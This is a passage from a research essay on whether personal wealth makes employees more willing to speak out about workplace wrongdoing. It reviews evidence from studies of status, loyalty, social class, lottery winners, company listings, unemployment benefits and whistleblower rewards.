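In *Middle-Status Conformity* (2001), the sociologists Damon Phillips and Ezra Zuckerman argued that people of middle status conform more than those above or below them. People at the top are secure enough to break with convention, and people at the bottom have little standing to lose. Those in between could still lose their place, so they do what others expect. Phillips and Zuckerman found support for this among stock analysts and Silicon Valley law firms.

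If the theory applies to employees, middle managers should be the most likely to stay silent. Kennedy looked for this pattern in the federal survey and found no clear evidence of it. However, she measured formal rank, and status also depends on how much colleagues respect someone, so an engineer with no subordinates may have high status.

Fear of losing status may keep some senior people cautious even though they could afford to lose their jobs. In *Holding Your Place* (2010), Nathan Pettit, Kevyn Yong and Sandra Spataro found that people value a position more when they might lose it than when they might gain it. People show similar loss aversion with money, but savings can't restore colleagues' regard or a place in important meetings, as the officials in Weisband and Franck's study knew.

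Wealth might make losing status matter more, because status may be the main thing a job still gives someone who has enough to live on. Or wealth may bring her status of its own, through philanthropy or investing, so that she cares less about what her former colleagues think. The experiments on status don't show which is more common.

### Loyal to colleagues or to the organisation

Reporting wrongdoing often sets loyalty against fairness. In *The Whistleblower's Dilemma and the Fairness–Loyalty Tradeoff* (2013), Adam Waytz, James Dungan and Liane Young found that people who valued fairness more highly relative to loyalty were more willing to report wrongdoing. Writing a short essay about the importance of fairness also made participants more willing to report than writing one about loyalty.

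If a few paragraphs can change what people say they would do, a workplace that constantly praises loyalty to the team might have a larger effect in the other direction. Share grants may add to this effect, because colleagues who all hold shares know that a disclosure could cost them all money. A wealthy enough insider can bear her own loss, but she can't cover the losses of several hundred colleagues, some of whom may be counting on their shares to buy a house.

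Whether loyalty discourages a report depends on who has done wrong. In *Whistleblowing and Group Affiliation*, Bergemann and Aven (2023) argued that employees in a close-knit group within an organisation, such as a work team, will protect a member who does wrong, but will be more willing to report an outsider because they expect their friends to back them up. Data on more than 42,000 federal employees and an experiment with imagined cases supported both predictions.

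Members of a close-knit group may protect one another even in an institution that emphasises honesty. Bergemann and Aven cite a study of midshipmen at the US Naval Academy, whose honour code forbids lying, cheating and stealing. About 30% did not report violations they had witnessed, out of loyalty to their peers.

The people who become richest from a company's shares often joined early and may have worked beside its founders for years. If a founder is responsible for misconduct, a wealthy early employee might be slower to report it than a recent recruit with no savings, because the founder belongs to her own close-knit group. This could happen even if she isn't afraid of retaliation and has sold all her shares. But she might readily report a newly hired executive for the same conduct. A study of rich insiders that ignored who the wrongdoer was could miss both effects, because they would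 partly cancel out.

Strong identification can also be a reason to object. Someone who cares about an organisation has more reason to protect it from a scandal than someone who is only there for the pay. According to Bergemann and Aven, the prevailing view among researchers since the mid-1980s has been that whistleblowers are trying to help their organisation, and that most report internally, where the problem can be corrected without embarrassing anyone. The loyal corporate whistleblowers in Near and Miceli's case studies, who went to management first, fit this view. So does Rusbult and colleagues' finding that employees with more invested in their jobs were more inclined to speak up.

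The two accounts are compatible if identification makes people slower to decide that a practice is wrong but, once they have decided, gives them a stronger motive to get it changed, at least when the culprit isn't a close colleague. A single measure of how much people speak up could then rise or fall with identification, depending on how obvious the wrongdoing is. Falsified safety tests are hard to excuse, and a devoted employee may be the first to complain about them. She is more likely to excuse an aggressive but legal sales practice, especially if she helped to design it.

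Identification with the organisation, like a financial stake, should encourage private objections more than public ones. A devoted employee may seem silent to outsiders even though she has been arguing privately with the directors for months. If they ignore her, she may feel betrayed, and may then go public with more determination than a colleague who never cared much.

Kennedy advises seeking out employees who identify only weakly with the organisation, including newcomers and people who seem unsure that they want to be there. Managers tend to distrust these employees, but the employees' moral judgment may be less distorted. She also suggests that people keep a journal as they rise, so that they can later check what troubled them when they were junior. A researcher could similarly ask new employees to judge a set of company practices, then repeat the questions after promotions and share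 sales. If their judgments softened after promotions but not after share sales, that would suggest that the change came from rank rather than money.

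## Experiments on wealth, social class and moral behaviour

The economic model assumed that rich and poor insiders care equally about wrongdoing and differ only in how much they lose by objecting. If wealth itself made people care less, large savings might not make anyone more willing to speak out. Insider C, who has $30 million in savings, speaks because she values speaking at 0.20 and expects to lose 0.07 by doing so. If getting rich had lowered the value she places on speaking to 0.05, she would keep quiet, even though she could easily afford to speak.

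Psychologists usually study the link between wealth and moral behaviour through social class, meaning a person's standing relative to others in wealth, education and occupation. *Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior* (Piff, Stancato and colleagues, 2012) reported seven studies in which people of higher class behaved worse. In two of them, roadside observers in the San Francisco Bay Area judged drivers' class by rating their cars from 1 to 5 on make, age and appearance. In the others, participants placed themselves on a drawing of a ten-rung ladder whose top rung stood for the people with the most money, the most education and the best jobs.

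| Participants | Behaviour measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 274 drivers | Cutting off other cars at a junction | Odds 43% higher for each step in the car's rating |
| 152 drivers | Not stopping for a pedestrian | Odds 48% higher for each step |
| 105 students | Stated willingness to act unethically, from 1 to 7 | 0.13 points higher for each rung |
| 129 students | Sweets taken from a jar meant for children | 1.17 if led to feel high in rank, 0.60 if led to feel low |
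| 108 adults | Chance of telling a job candidate an awkward truth | 4.55 percentage points lower for each rung |
| 195 adults | Points added to a dice score | 0.22 more for each rung |
| 90 people | Stated willingness to steal, take bribes or overcharge at work, from 1 to 7 | 0.13 points higher for each rung |

The job would end in six months, but the candidate wanted to stay for at least two years. In the dice game, a computer showed every player rolls that added up to 12, and reporting a higher score improved the chance of winning a $50 voucher. Of the 195 players, 31 claimed more than 12.

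Only the experiment with the sweets used random assignment to make some students feel upper-class. Students compared themselves with people at either the very bottom or the very top of the social ladder, and comparing themselves with the bottom made them feel richer. The comparison did not change how much money they had, so the experiment resembles those that make people feel powerful for a few minutes.

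Piff and colleagues attributed the pattern partly to greed, which upper-class participants judged less harshly. They also suggested that rich people can more easily withstand the consequences of breaking rules. Wealth makes the consequences of reporting someone else easier to withstand too, so a rich person could be more inclined both to break rules and to report others who break them.

The paper cites the whistleblowers Sherron Watkins of Enron and Cynthia Cooper of WorldCom, a telecommunications company, as exceptions to the trend. Both were vice-presidents, which makes them upper-class by occupation, but social class is not the same as shareholdings. Friebel and Guriev noted that Watkins had missed out on Enron's stock-option windfall.

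### Too many successes

The psychologist Gregory Francis objected that the seven studies had succeeded too often. According to Discover's *rich people may not be so unethical*, he calculated that studies of this size each had about a 50% to 88% chance of detecting effects like those reported, even if the effects were real, so the chance that all seven would succeed was about 2%. He suspected that the researchers had left out failed studies or had analysed the data in ways that made success more likely. Piff and colleagues denied having any unpublished experiments and disputed the assumptions behind his figure.

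Five of the seven results for social class only just passed the usual test of statistical significance. The statistician Andrew Gelman, who hadn't examined the paper in detail, complained in *The problems are everywhere, once you know to look* (2016) that it presented a p-value below 0.04 as stronger evidence than one below 0.05. The effect could still have been real but exaggerated, and only new data could settle that.

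New data have mostly gone against the original claim. Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Social status and unethical behavior*, repeated both driving studies with larger samples and a preregistered analysis plan, and found no evidence that higher-status drivers behaved worse. Balakrishnan and colleagues (2017), in *A 4-study replication of the moderating effects of greed*, repeated the last study in the table four times. In the original, lower-class participants who had just listed three benefits of greed became as willing to misbehave as upper-class ones. FORRT's *Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior*, an entry in a register of replications, lists the results of the four repeats as mixed, but adds that when the researchers pooled them with the original, greed did not affect the link between class and misconduct.

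The largest test is Batruch, Sommet and Autin's *Advancing the psychology of social class with large-scale replications in four countries* (2025). They recruited 33,536 people in the United States, France, Switzerland and India to test 35 claims about class, including the one about the job candidate. The original study found an association between class and dishonesty equivalent to a correlation of about 0.24. Batruch and colleagues found −0.03 in the United States, France and Switzerland, and −0.12 in India, so people of higher class were slightly more honest, if anything. The Swiss result was not statistically significant, and a correlation of 0.03 is too small to matter in practice.

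Participants in the replications only said what they would do in an imaginary negotiation, but the original study has the same weakness. The replications leave little reason to think that rich insiders start out with worse morals than anyone else.

### Letters for somebody else

Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop (2021), in *Higher socioeconomic status does not predict decreased prosocial behavior*, observed how rich and poor people behaved when they didn't know they were being studied. The researchers chose 180 households in expensive streets and 180 in cheap social housing in a medium-sized Dutch city. The rich households had an average wealth of about €2.5 million and the poor ones about €27,000. Someone in a postal uniform put an envelope addressed to a man called Joost through each household's letterbox, as if by mistake.

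Each semi-transparent envelope contained a card from Joost's grandfather, along with either a banknote or a bank-transfer card for €5 or €20. Only Joost could use the transfer card, so the household gained nothing by keeping it. To return the letter, people only had to drop it in a public mailbox. The researchers also sent some households a letter promising them €20 if they posted an enclosed envelope for a study of postal services.

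| Envelope | Posted by rich households | Posted by poor households |
|---|---:|---:|
| Joost's, with a transfer card | 86% | 48% |
| Joost's, with cash | 77% | 28% |
| Postal study, with €20 for the sender | 69% | 60% |

Overall, rich households returned 81% of Joost's letters and poor ones 38%. Andreoni and colleagues checked several mundane explanations for this gap. They posted 85 letters themselves, and all but one arrived. In a survey of 45 social-housing tenants, 89% knew how to forward a misdelivered letter. When the researchers changed the card to say that Joost was struggling to pay his bills, poor households returned about as many letters as before.

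The third row suggests that poor households had no general difficulty posting letters. They posted more when they stood to gain €20 than when the letter was for Joost, whereas rich households posted fewer. The comparison isn't exact, because some people may have distrusted the offer, and only 90 households received it.

In a working paper, *Are the rich more selfish than the poor* (2017), Andreoni and colleagues had explained the whole gap by financial need. A €20 note is worth more to a poor household, and money worries can make people less likely to run small errands for strangers. Two results support this explanation. Poor households were 20 percentage points less likely to return cash than a transfer card, compared with 9 points for rich ones. Their return rate also fell by about 8 points with each week since payday, while the rate for rich households did not change. Once a mathematical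 model of the decision included both pressures, the researchers could not distinguish the preferences of rich and poor.

Andreoni and colleagues are more cautious in the published version. After they adjusted for payday and the distance to a mailbox, rich households were still 31 percentage points more likely to return a transfer card. The researchers say that wealth, education or social status could explain the remaining difference, and that their data can't show which.

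The need explanation fits the cushion idea well. If it is right, money lets people act on values they already hold, and an engineer who worries about her rent might act differently once she has savings. But returning Joost's letter took an estimated three minutes and carried no risk. An employee who reports her manager may lose her career, and she may have far more than €2.5 million at stake.

*Human altruistic tendencies vary with both the costliness of selfless acts* describes an experiment in which researchers left letters for passers-by to find. People were about half as likely to return a letter if it probably meant going to a post office and buying a stamp, and they returned fewer in poorer suburbs. In *Lost Letter Measure of Variation in Altruistic Behaviour in 20 Neighbourhoods*, Holland, Silva and Mace (2012) found that the odds of return in London were 91% lower in the poorest neighbourhoods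 than in the wealthiest. Because nobody knows who picked up those letters, Andreoni and colleagues delivered theirs to particular homes.

Survey results point in the same direction. *A Large Scale Test of the Effect of Social Class* (Korndörfer, Egloff and Schmukle, 2015) drew mostly on German and American panels and found that people of higher class generally reported more giving, volunteering and helping. Rich people may be keener to look generous in a survey, but that can't explain the envelope results.

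### Independent people and accusers

Money, like power, might also affect dissent by making people rely less on others and care less about what they think.

Trautmann, van de Kuilen and Zeckhauser (2013), in *Social Class and (Un)Ethical Behavior*, measured independence in a representative panel of Dutch adults. Respondents rated how important it was to them to be independent, responsible, helpful, obedient and polite. The researchers scored people as more independent if they rated independence high and the other four low. By this measure, people with more wealth, income or education were more independent, but wealth accounted for only about 2% of the variation and education for about 5%.

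A difference of that size can have only a small effect on dissent. An effect of 2% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.14. If independence had a correlation of 0.3 with reporting wrongdoing, which would be strong for a personality trait, the link from wealth to reporting through independence would be about 0.04. If half of all witnesses report what they see, roughly 52% of the wealthier half would report, compared with 48% of the rest.

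Even that small effect depends on a finding that does not hold everywhere. In a four-country study by Batruch and colleagues, higher-class people saw themselves as more independent of others only in India. In three of the countries, they minded losing their distinctiveness less than other people did, although an older study had suggested that they dislike it. They had a stronger sense of control over their lives, except in India. This sense of control could matter more for speaking out than a wish to be different, because people who think their actions have effects may expect a complaint to succeed.

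Someone who ignores fashion or speaks bluntly at dinner may still be unwilling to accuse a colleague. An accusation harms a particular person, and the accuser usually needs other people to believe and support her. Someone with low ratings for politeness and obedience might find it easier to offend a manager, but a low rating for helpfulness could just as well mean that she doesn't care about the victims.

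Trautmann and colleagues' other results do not suggest that independence changes moral behaviour much. They had 470 members of the panel play a game for money with an anonymous partner. The partner could settle for €5 each or trust the panel member to divide €15. The panel member could then split it evenly or take €11 and leave the partner with €4. About 49% chose to take the €11. Wealthier people did so 1 percentage point less often than others, and no measure of status made a significant difference. However, people counted as wealthier if they held at least two of four kinds of asset, such as a savings account and a life insurance policy, so the group was not especially rich.

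When 337 panel members rated how justifiable various kinds of misconduct were, from 1 to 10, the wealthier group was 0.7 points more lenient about cheating on taxes. It was no more lenient about taking bribes or lying for personal gain. People with permanent jobs were almost 0.8 points stricter about both bribes and lying than people with temporary jobs. Job security is a little like a financial cushion, but permanent employees also tended to be older, and older people generally gave stricter answers.

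Trautmann and colleagues argue that people judge misconduct partly by what they would have to give up to avoid it. They point out that professionals condemn unethical practices in other occupations but excuse those common among their own colleagues. A wealthy engineer might be shocked by a forged expense claim but relaxed about a misleading safety benchmark if everyone she works with has helped to produce one. Her judgment would then depend more on her occupation than on her wealth.

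Class may also affect which reasons for speaking out matter to people. In the United States and India, Batruch and colleagues found that higher-class people were more willing to sacrifice one life to save several, a choice that puts results ahead of rules. *Social class and moral judgment* reports that higher-class respondents were slightly less inclined to judge by fixed duties (correlation −0.10). Rich insiders might therefore be slightly more likely to keep quiet when they think objecting would change nothing.

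A wealthy insider may have more reason to expect to be taken seriously. Andreoni and colleagues note that richer Dutch people express more trust in the government, the police and the press, which are where an external whistleblower would go. But if she took part in the misconduct herself, admitting it could hurt her more than it would hurt a poorer colleague. In a survey of 2,110 Americans, *High-status individuals are held to higher ethical standards* found that people judged the same misdeeds more harshly when the culprit had high status.

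All of these studies measure how people cheat, share or judge, and none tested whether participants would defy an employer. Most also compare people who differ in education, age and upbringing as well as money. The Dutch households with €2.5 million might have returned Joost's letter just as reliably when they had €27,000, if the habits that made them return it also helped them get rich. To isolate the effect of money, researchers need to study people who received it by chance.

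## Lottery wins, share flotations and other windfalls

Lotteries make people richer by chance. As in the Indian share draws, winners and losers with the same number of tickets should be alike on average, so if the winners then behave differently, the money is the likely reason. This avoids the problem that people who believe in a company tend to hold more of its shares, because that belief doesn't affect their chance of winning a lottery.

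The number of tickets matters because people who buy more win more often and may differ in other ways. Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, in *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (2017), used unusually good Swedish records to deal with this. One of their three lotteries was a bank account that paid prizes instead of interest. In the December 1990 draw, 1,509 account holders each won one prize of a type whose size didn't depend on their balance, and the researchers compared these winners only with one another. In a subscription lottery, they matched each big winner with up to 100 people of the same age and sex who held the same number of tickets and hadn't won a large prize.

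Economists have mostly used lotteries to study how much people work, and the main studies did not measure complaints or whistleblowing. Their results are still relevant to dissent, because Near and Miceli traced an employer's power to the employee's need for pay, and someone who needs her pay less after a windfall will probably choose to earn less.

### What a million dollars does to earnings

For *Estimating the Effect of Unearned Income on Labor Earnings, Savings, and Consumption* (2001), Imbens, Rubin and Sacerdote surveyed people who had played the Massachusetts lottery in the mid-1980s. Their main sample had 237 winners of large prizes, which averaged $1.1 million and came in 20 yearly instalments, and 259 people who had won between $100 and $5,000. Social security records gave everyone's earnings for six years before and after the win. Winners earned about 11 cents less from work for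 each extra dollar of prize money a year.

Cesarini and colleagues analysed 247,425 observations of working-age lottery players. Most players had won very little, but almost 1,500 prizes were worth at least a million kronor, or about $140,000. Winners' yearly earnings fell almost at once by about 1.1% of the prize and stayed lower for more than ten years. Shorter hours accounted for about four-fifths of the fall in wages.

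*How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2023), the largest of the American studies, used the tax records of 90,731 people who had won at least $30,000 in a lottery. The records don't show how many tickets anyone bought, so the researchers compared winners with people who won in later years. The two groups' earnings had followed almost the same path before the first group won. Afterwards, the winners' yearly earnings fell by $2.30 for every $100 of extra wealth. But the median gain was only about $44,000 per adult after tax, and people who won more than $1 million responded much less, cutting their earnings by less than $1 per $100.

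The table converts each result to a prize of $1 million. The Massachusetts prize comes in instalments of $50,000 a year, and the others are lump sums after tax. The rows are in 1986, 2010 and 2016 dollars respectively, as in the original studies.

| Study | Fall in yearly earnings after a $1 million prize | Share of average earnings |
|---|---:|---:|
| Imbens and colleagues | $5,500 | 38% |
| Cesarini and colleagues | $10,700 | 39% |
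| Golosov and colleagues, average rate | $23,000 | 67% |
| Golosov and colleagues, rate for prizes above $1 million | Less than $10,000 | Less than 29% |

The third row is the least reliable, because it applies a rate that comes mostly from much smaller prizes. The other rows suggest that a million dollars leads people with ordinary incomes to give up between a quarter and two-fifths of their earnings. Although that is a large change, most winners still have a job and report to a boss.

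None of these rates can be extrapolated to $30 million, the cushion of insiders C and D. At the average American rate, a $30 million prize would cut yearly earnings by $690,000, about 20 times what the winners had been earning. Even the Swedish rate implies a cut of about $320,000. As Golosov and colleagues note, earnings can't fall below zero, so the effect of each additional dollar must eventually disappear.

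The 43 biggest winners in Massachusetts give a rough idea of how very large windfalls affect work. They received an average of $160,000 a year, more than nine times what they had been earning. In the year before the win, 70% of them had some earnings. Six years after it, 33% still did, although the prize had made paid work financially unnecessary. Among the small-prize winners, the share fell from 69% to 57% over the same period, partly because they were getting older.

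Relative to their pay, these people were richer than C. Their prizes came to about 185 years of their old earnings, while $30 million is 60 years' pay for an engineer who earns $500,000. But there were only 43 of them, a fifth were over 65 when they won, and winners of larger prizes were less likely to answer the survey. Imbens and colleagues also found that prize size was related to winners' earlier characteristics, which shouldn't happen if prize size is random. The relationship was no longer statistically significant once they left out the biggest winners, so the evidence is weakest for the people most like a rich insider.

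### Who stays, and where the others go

The size of the prize only partly explains who stops working. In *Work centrality and post-award work behavior of lottery winners* (2004), Arvey, Harpaz and Liao asked winners whether they had kept working and how important work was in their lives (work centrality). Among winners of large amounts, those who considered work more important were less likely to quit. The Christian Science Monitor's *Powerball numbers* describes what appears to be the same survey, of winners in Iowa and Ohio. Of 185 winners, 63% kept working full-time at the same company.

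Money may not always give people the independence to speak. A wealthy engineer who cares a great deal about her work will probably stay in her job, where she can object from the inside, but she will also mind losing work that her savings can't replace. A colleague who worked only for the money has less to fear from dismissal once he is rich, but he may also have less reason to care what the company does, and may simply leave.

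*Labor Supply Effects of Winning a Lottery*, by Picchio, Suetens and van Ours, reports something similar in the Netherlands. Winners cut their hours but seldom left the labour force, and the effects were mostly among young single people without children. Many technology staff fit that description, though the Dutch winners did not also receive a stake in their employer.

Cesarini and colleagues found no evidence that a windfall led people to look for a better employer. Swedish lottery winners were no more likely than others to change employer, workplace, occupation or industry.

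Golosov and colleagues ranked American employers by average pay and estimated how an extra $10,000 a year in unearned income, roughly what a $230,000 windfall would provide over a lifetime, affected lottery winners' job moves. The extra income hardly changed the chance of having switched employer, but it raised the chance of having gone to a lower-paying employer from 23% to about 25% and reduced the chance of having gone to a higher-paying one from 24% to about 22%. The researchers attribute this to winners accepting lower pay for a job they like better. Among people who already had high incomes, the change was almost entirely a fall in moves to better-paying firms.

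Some winners may use the money to move to a company they consider more ethical. An engineer who dislikes her employer's conduct might choose exit, leaving without ever raising her objection. This is speculation, because tax records don't show why people changed jobs, and they may have had other reasons, such as a shorter commute.

Tax records also don't show how a winner who stays in the job behaves there. An employee who starts contradicting her manager every week can have the same earnings as one who never says a word. The two might even bargain differently over pay, but a fall in earnings that comes mainly from shorter hours is little evidence of that.

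Researchers could close this gap by linking lottery records to complaints received by regulators. In the American data, roughly 9,000 winners, about 10% of the total, gained more than $200,000 each. If 1% of employees made such a complaint in a given year and money made no difference, about 90 of these winners would complain. A rise to 135 would be too large to attribute to chance. The Swedish data, with fewer than 1,500 large prizes, would yield only about 15 complaints a year, too few to detect the same proportional rise with any confidence. Even the American comparison would miss objections that people raised inside the company.

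### Politics after a windfall

Of the outcomes researchers have measured after windfalls, political opinions and voting are the closest to speaking out. In *Personal Income and Attitudes toward Redistribution*, Doherty, Gerber and Green (2006) surveyed American lottery winners and found that larger prizes made people more hostile to inheritance taxes but had much less effect on their broader views about inequality and the role of government. In *Does Money Make People Right-Wing and Inegalitarian?*, Powdthavee and Oswald (2014) used a long-running household survey to follow British lottery winners. Winners were more likely to switch their support to the Conservatives, especially after larger wins.

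These changes in opinion suggest that people's views can shift towards their new financial interests, though they don't show that winners became more willing to voice those views. An insider whose fortune is in company shares has an interest in thinking well of the company. If her judgment shifts in the same way, she may see less to object to, much as Kennedy expects of people who have been promoted.

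Evidence on political participation is thinner. Akee, Copeland and colleagues (2020), in *Human Capital and Voting Behavior across Generations*, studied families in North Carolina who began to receive a share of the profits from a casino on Cherokee land. The payments had no detectable effect on whether parents voted, but children from the poorer families were more likely to vote when they grew up. The money seems to have affected voting through the children's upbringing.

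But voting takes little effort, and because the ballot is secret, voters face no retaliation that money could protect them from. The parents' result counts against the idea that money makes people generally more assertive, but it is weak evidence about employees who would speak out if they weren't afraid of losing their income.

### When a company lists

Share flotations, or stock-market listings, are more relevant to technology staff than lotteries are, but they are harder to study because companies choose when to list. A company might list just as its best ideas run out, and its inventors might leave for that reason rather than because of their new wealth.

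In *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015), Shai Bernstein compared American companies that filed to list and did so with companies that filed and then withdrew. Whether a company completes its listing depends partly on how the stock market performs in the weeks after it files, which is largely a matter of luck. This let him separate the effect of listing from other differences between the two groups.

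Inventors were more likely to leave companies that had listed. Those who stayed produced lower-quality patents, measured by how often later patents cited them. Listed companies also hired new inventors and bought more technology from outside.

Personal wealth could explain the departures, since a listing lets inventors sell shares that were previously hard to sell. But a listing also brings quarterly results, public scrutiny and shareholders who may dislike uncertain research, so an inventor could leave because her work has become less interesting. The poorer patents of those who stayed fit either explanation, because newly rich inventors may try less hard and managers may steer staff towards safer projects.

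Where people go after leaving helps to choose between these explanations. In *Going Entrepreneurial?* (2017), Tania Babina, Paige Ouimet and Rebecca Zarutskie used US census records that match workers to employers, and found that going public led more employees to leave for start-ups but didn't change the rate at which they left for established firms. If going public had made the company a worse place to work, departures to both should have risen. Babina and colleagues argued that employees with share grants had become rich enough to bear the risk of joining a start-up, or could more easily fund one.

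Some people may instead leave after a listing because they enjoy working for small young companies, and a listing is often the point at which a company stops being one. They would move to another start-up even if their shares had made them nothing. Wealth is still a plausible part of the explanation, because savings make it easier to take the risk of a start-up job.

Lottery winners don't show the same interest in ambitious ventures. In the American data, an extra $100,000 made people about half a percentage point more likely to move from a job into self-employment paying $15,000 a year or less, but no more likely to move into better-paid self-employment. In Sweden, income from self-employment fell after a win. Technology staff are more likely to have an idea worth pursuing and former colleagues who will join them, so they may respond to the same money quite differently.

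Like the lottery records, both studies of listings are limited as evidence about dissent because they count departures, and nobody knows how many of the people who left had objected first or explained themselves afterwards. A patent database does not distinguish an inventor who quit over a safety problem from one who quit to build a rival product. The studies do support the claim that a listing makes some of a company's most skilled people more likely to leave.

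### A prize and a share grant of the same size

A lottery prize adds to a person's cushion without changing her stake. Company shares can add to either, and the earlier logarithmic model shows how much that matters. As before, Insider A would probably earn another $2 million elsewhere and has a 50% chance of losing her whole stake if she speaks. The table shows how her expected cost of speaking changes when she receives $1 million in different ways. The other amounts are in millions of dollars.

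| Change in A's position | Cushion | Stake | Expected cost of speaking |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No change | 0.2 | 2 | 0.32 |
| She wins $1 million in a lottery | 1.2 | 2 | 0.24 |
| She is granted another $1 million in unvested shares | 0.2 | 3 | 0.43 |
| Half her existing shares vest and she sells them | 1.2 | 1 | 0.14 |

The prize and the new grant make her equally rich on paper, but the prize makes her more willing to speak out and the grant makes her less so. If she values speaking at 0.20, she stays quiet after winning $1 million and would need a prize of about $1.9 million to speak. Selling $1 million of her own shares is enough, although it makes her no richer, because it both shrinks her stake and builds her cushion. Lottery studies could therefore understate how a large share sale affects an employee's independence, and they can't be used to predict the effect of unsold shares.

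Lottery winners also don't see their prize coming, whereas staff may expect a listing for years. Golosov and colleagues warn that people adjust to money they expect before it arrives, so comparing behaviour just before and just after can miss part of the effect. A year before the listing, an employee who is confident of a fortune might already feel secure enough to argue with her managers, or she might be at her most careful because she still has so much to lose.

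Lottery winners also have no reason to feel grateful to their employer for the money. Employees who receive share grants may feel grateful, and this could cancel some of the freedom to speak out that the shares give them. Neither the lottery studies nor the studies of listings measure gratitude.

The lottery comparison may be too pessimistic in one respect, because a prize usually makes only one person in an office rich and leaves her colleagues as dependent on their pay as before. After a listing, hundreds of colleagues may be able to sell shares within the same few weeks. In Ercole's account of the health service, reports fail because nobody will risk backing them up, and a single lottery winner cannot change that. Engineers who have all just sold their shares could have enough money to take that risk for one another.

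## Field data on reporting: unemployment benefits, rewards and stock options

Lottery and census records show what people do after they come into money, but not whether they complain, and the files of regulators and courts list complaints without recording what the complainants own. Researchers have worked around this by looking for changes in what people gain or lose financially by reporting.

### Unemployment benefits and safety complaints

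The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates workplace safety in the US. Employee complaints trigger more than half of its inspections, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Racial Disparities Affect the Processing of Whistleblower Complaints* (2025), which describes a set of over 285,000 complaints from 2012 to 2019. An employee who complains may lose her job for it, even though this is illegal. Unemployment benefits give her a small financial cushion if that happens.

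Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *The effect of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, found that employees filed more safety complaints with the regulator after large increases in unemployment benefits. Each US state sets its own benefits and changes them at different times, so workplaces in other states can serve as a comparison. Violations and penalties also rose, which suggests that the extra complaints had substance.

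The effects were concentrated in firms where Heese and Pérez-Cavazos thought retaliation more likely, because these firms had poorer employee relations, weaker internal controls and less monitoring. The earlier inequality predicts this, since it multiplies the loss from retaliation, *L*, by the chance of retaliation, *r*. Reducing *L* should therefore matter little at a company that rarely retaliates.

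*The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, another version of the study, estimates that a law that completely prevented whistleblowers from losing their jobs would raise complaints by 36.9%. No state has passed such a law, so the figure is extrapolated from benefit increases that covered only part of the loss. How much this increase would matter depends on how many people already complain. It would bring the share of witnesses who report a hazard to 68% if half already do, but only to 14% if one in ten does, in which case most would still stay silent even with their jobs protected.

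Americans who resign usually can't claim unemployment benefits, so higher benefits make it safer to stay and complain without making it easier to leave. Savings help with both, and insider C's large savings helped more with resigning than with objecting. The same amount of money might therefore lead to fewer complaints as savings than as unemployment benefits.

### Could something else explain the extra complaints?

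States don't change benefits at random. A state that raises them may also raise its minimum wage or expand health insurance for the poor, and either could make employees less afraid of their managers. A recession may lead governments to extend benefits and companies to cut spending on safety, in which case complaints would rise because workplaces had become more dangerous. The study's second version claims to rule out the possibility that the benefits themselves caused more violations. The effect was stronger at firms prone to retaliation, which also suggests that employees complained more because they were less afraid, although badly monitored firms might be the first to neglect safety in a recession.

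More generous benefits can also raise unemployment, which makes a lost job harder to replace and should discourage complaints. Acosta, Mueller and colleagues (2024) found that extending benefits raised the unemployment rate substantially when they had previously lasted only a short time, but hardly at all when they already lasted long, as in the Great Recession. If the increases raised unemployment, the study would understate how much a cushion helps.

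The complaint files also can't show how many people kept quiet. Weil, Costa and Schneider (2026) point out in *Labor Standards Compliance and Worker Complaints* that inspection records miss violations when workers don't complain. They surveyed shop and restaurant staff to measure both violations and complaints directly. Similar surveys before and after a benefit increase could show whether the share of witnesses who report rose.

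Research on legal protection supports the idea that fear of dismissal keeps people quiet. American employers can generally fire staff for any reason, but many states adopted exceptions for employees who file injury claims or blow the whistle. Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2024), in *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*, found that these exceptions substantially reduced injuries and explained 14% of the decline in fatal injury rates between 1979 and 1994. Some of the improvement may have come from injury claims, which make accidents more expensive for employers, rather than from whistleblowing.

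Employees face obstacles to reporting besides the fear of losing their jobs. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, point out that employees often don't know about regulators' whistleblowing programmes, or doubt that anyone will investigate a tip. Regulators increasingly issue press releases that promote these programmes and describe how whistleblowers helped with earlier cases. In the inequality, a press release that made employees more confident of an investigation would raise *p*, the chance of success, without changing their finances.

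### From an ordinary worker to a rich one

Benefits help an ordinary worker because they are large compared with what she has. Suppose a warehouse worker earns $40,000 a year and has $5,000 in savings. If she complains and is out of work for six months, she loses $20,000 in wages. Benefits of $300 a week for 26 weeks would leave her with $32,800 in savings and income for the year instead of $45,000, a utility loss of 0.32 on the logarithmic scale. If the state raises the benefit to $400 a week, the extra $2,600 reduces her utility loss by about a quarter, to 0.24.

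For insider A, who has $200,000 in savings and $2 million at stake, the same proportional cut would require a payment of about $370,000 on dismissal. If the money came as ordinary savings, she would need about $960,000, because she would have it whether or not the company punished her. An unemployment cheque would not help her, but reducing the financial loss from dismissal could still encourage people to report.

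The effect may be weaker for engineers, however. A worker who complains about a missing guard rail may be protecting her own life, so she has more to gain than an engineer who objects to the sale of a dangerous product. The study also tested the effect of slightly more protection on people with little money. An engineer with $500,000 in the bank may already have stopped worrying about rent, in which case another $5 million would do little to reduce her fear of dismissal. Most of the money she could lose is also in shares, which no unemployment scheme replaces.

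### Paying people who report

Some American laws pay people for information, which offsets some of what they may lose by reporting. Under the False Claims Act of 1863, a private person can sue a company on the government's behalf for defrauding it and receive 15% to 30% of any money recovered. The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 offers informants 10% to 30% of the penalties in cases brought by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock-market regulator.

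Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, examined 216 reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed a little under a fifth of them. Others, including journalists and industry regulators, exposed the rest, with investors, auditors and the SEC playing a smaller part than one might expect. Employees exposed a higher share of cases in healthcare, where government programmes pay many of the bills and the False Claims Act therefore offers informants a reward.

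The reward is a plausible reason for the difference, but access to information could be another. A clerk who processes hospital bills can see that the hospital is charging for operations it never performed, whereas few bank employees can tell whether the bank has valued its loans honestly. Dyck and colleagues concluded that both information and money affect who becomes a whistleblower.

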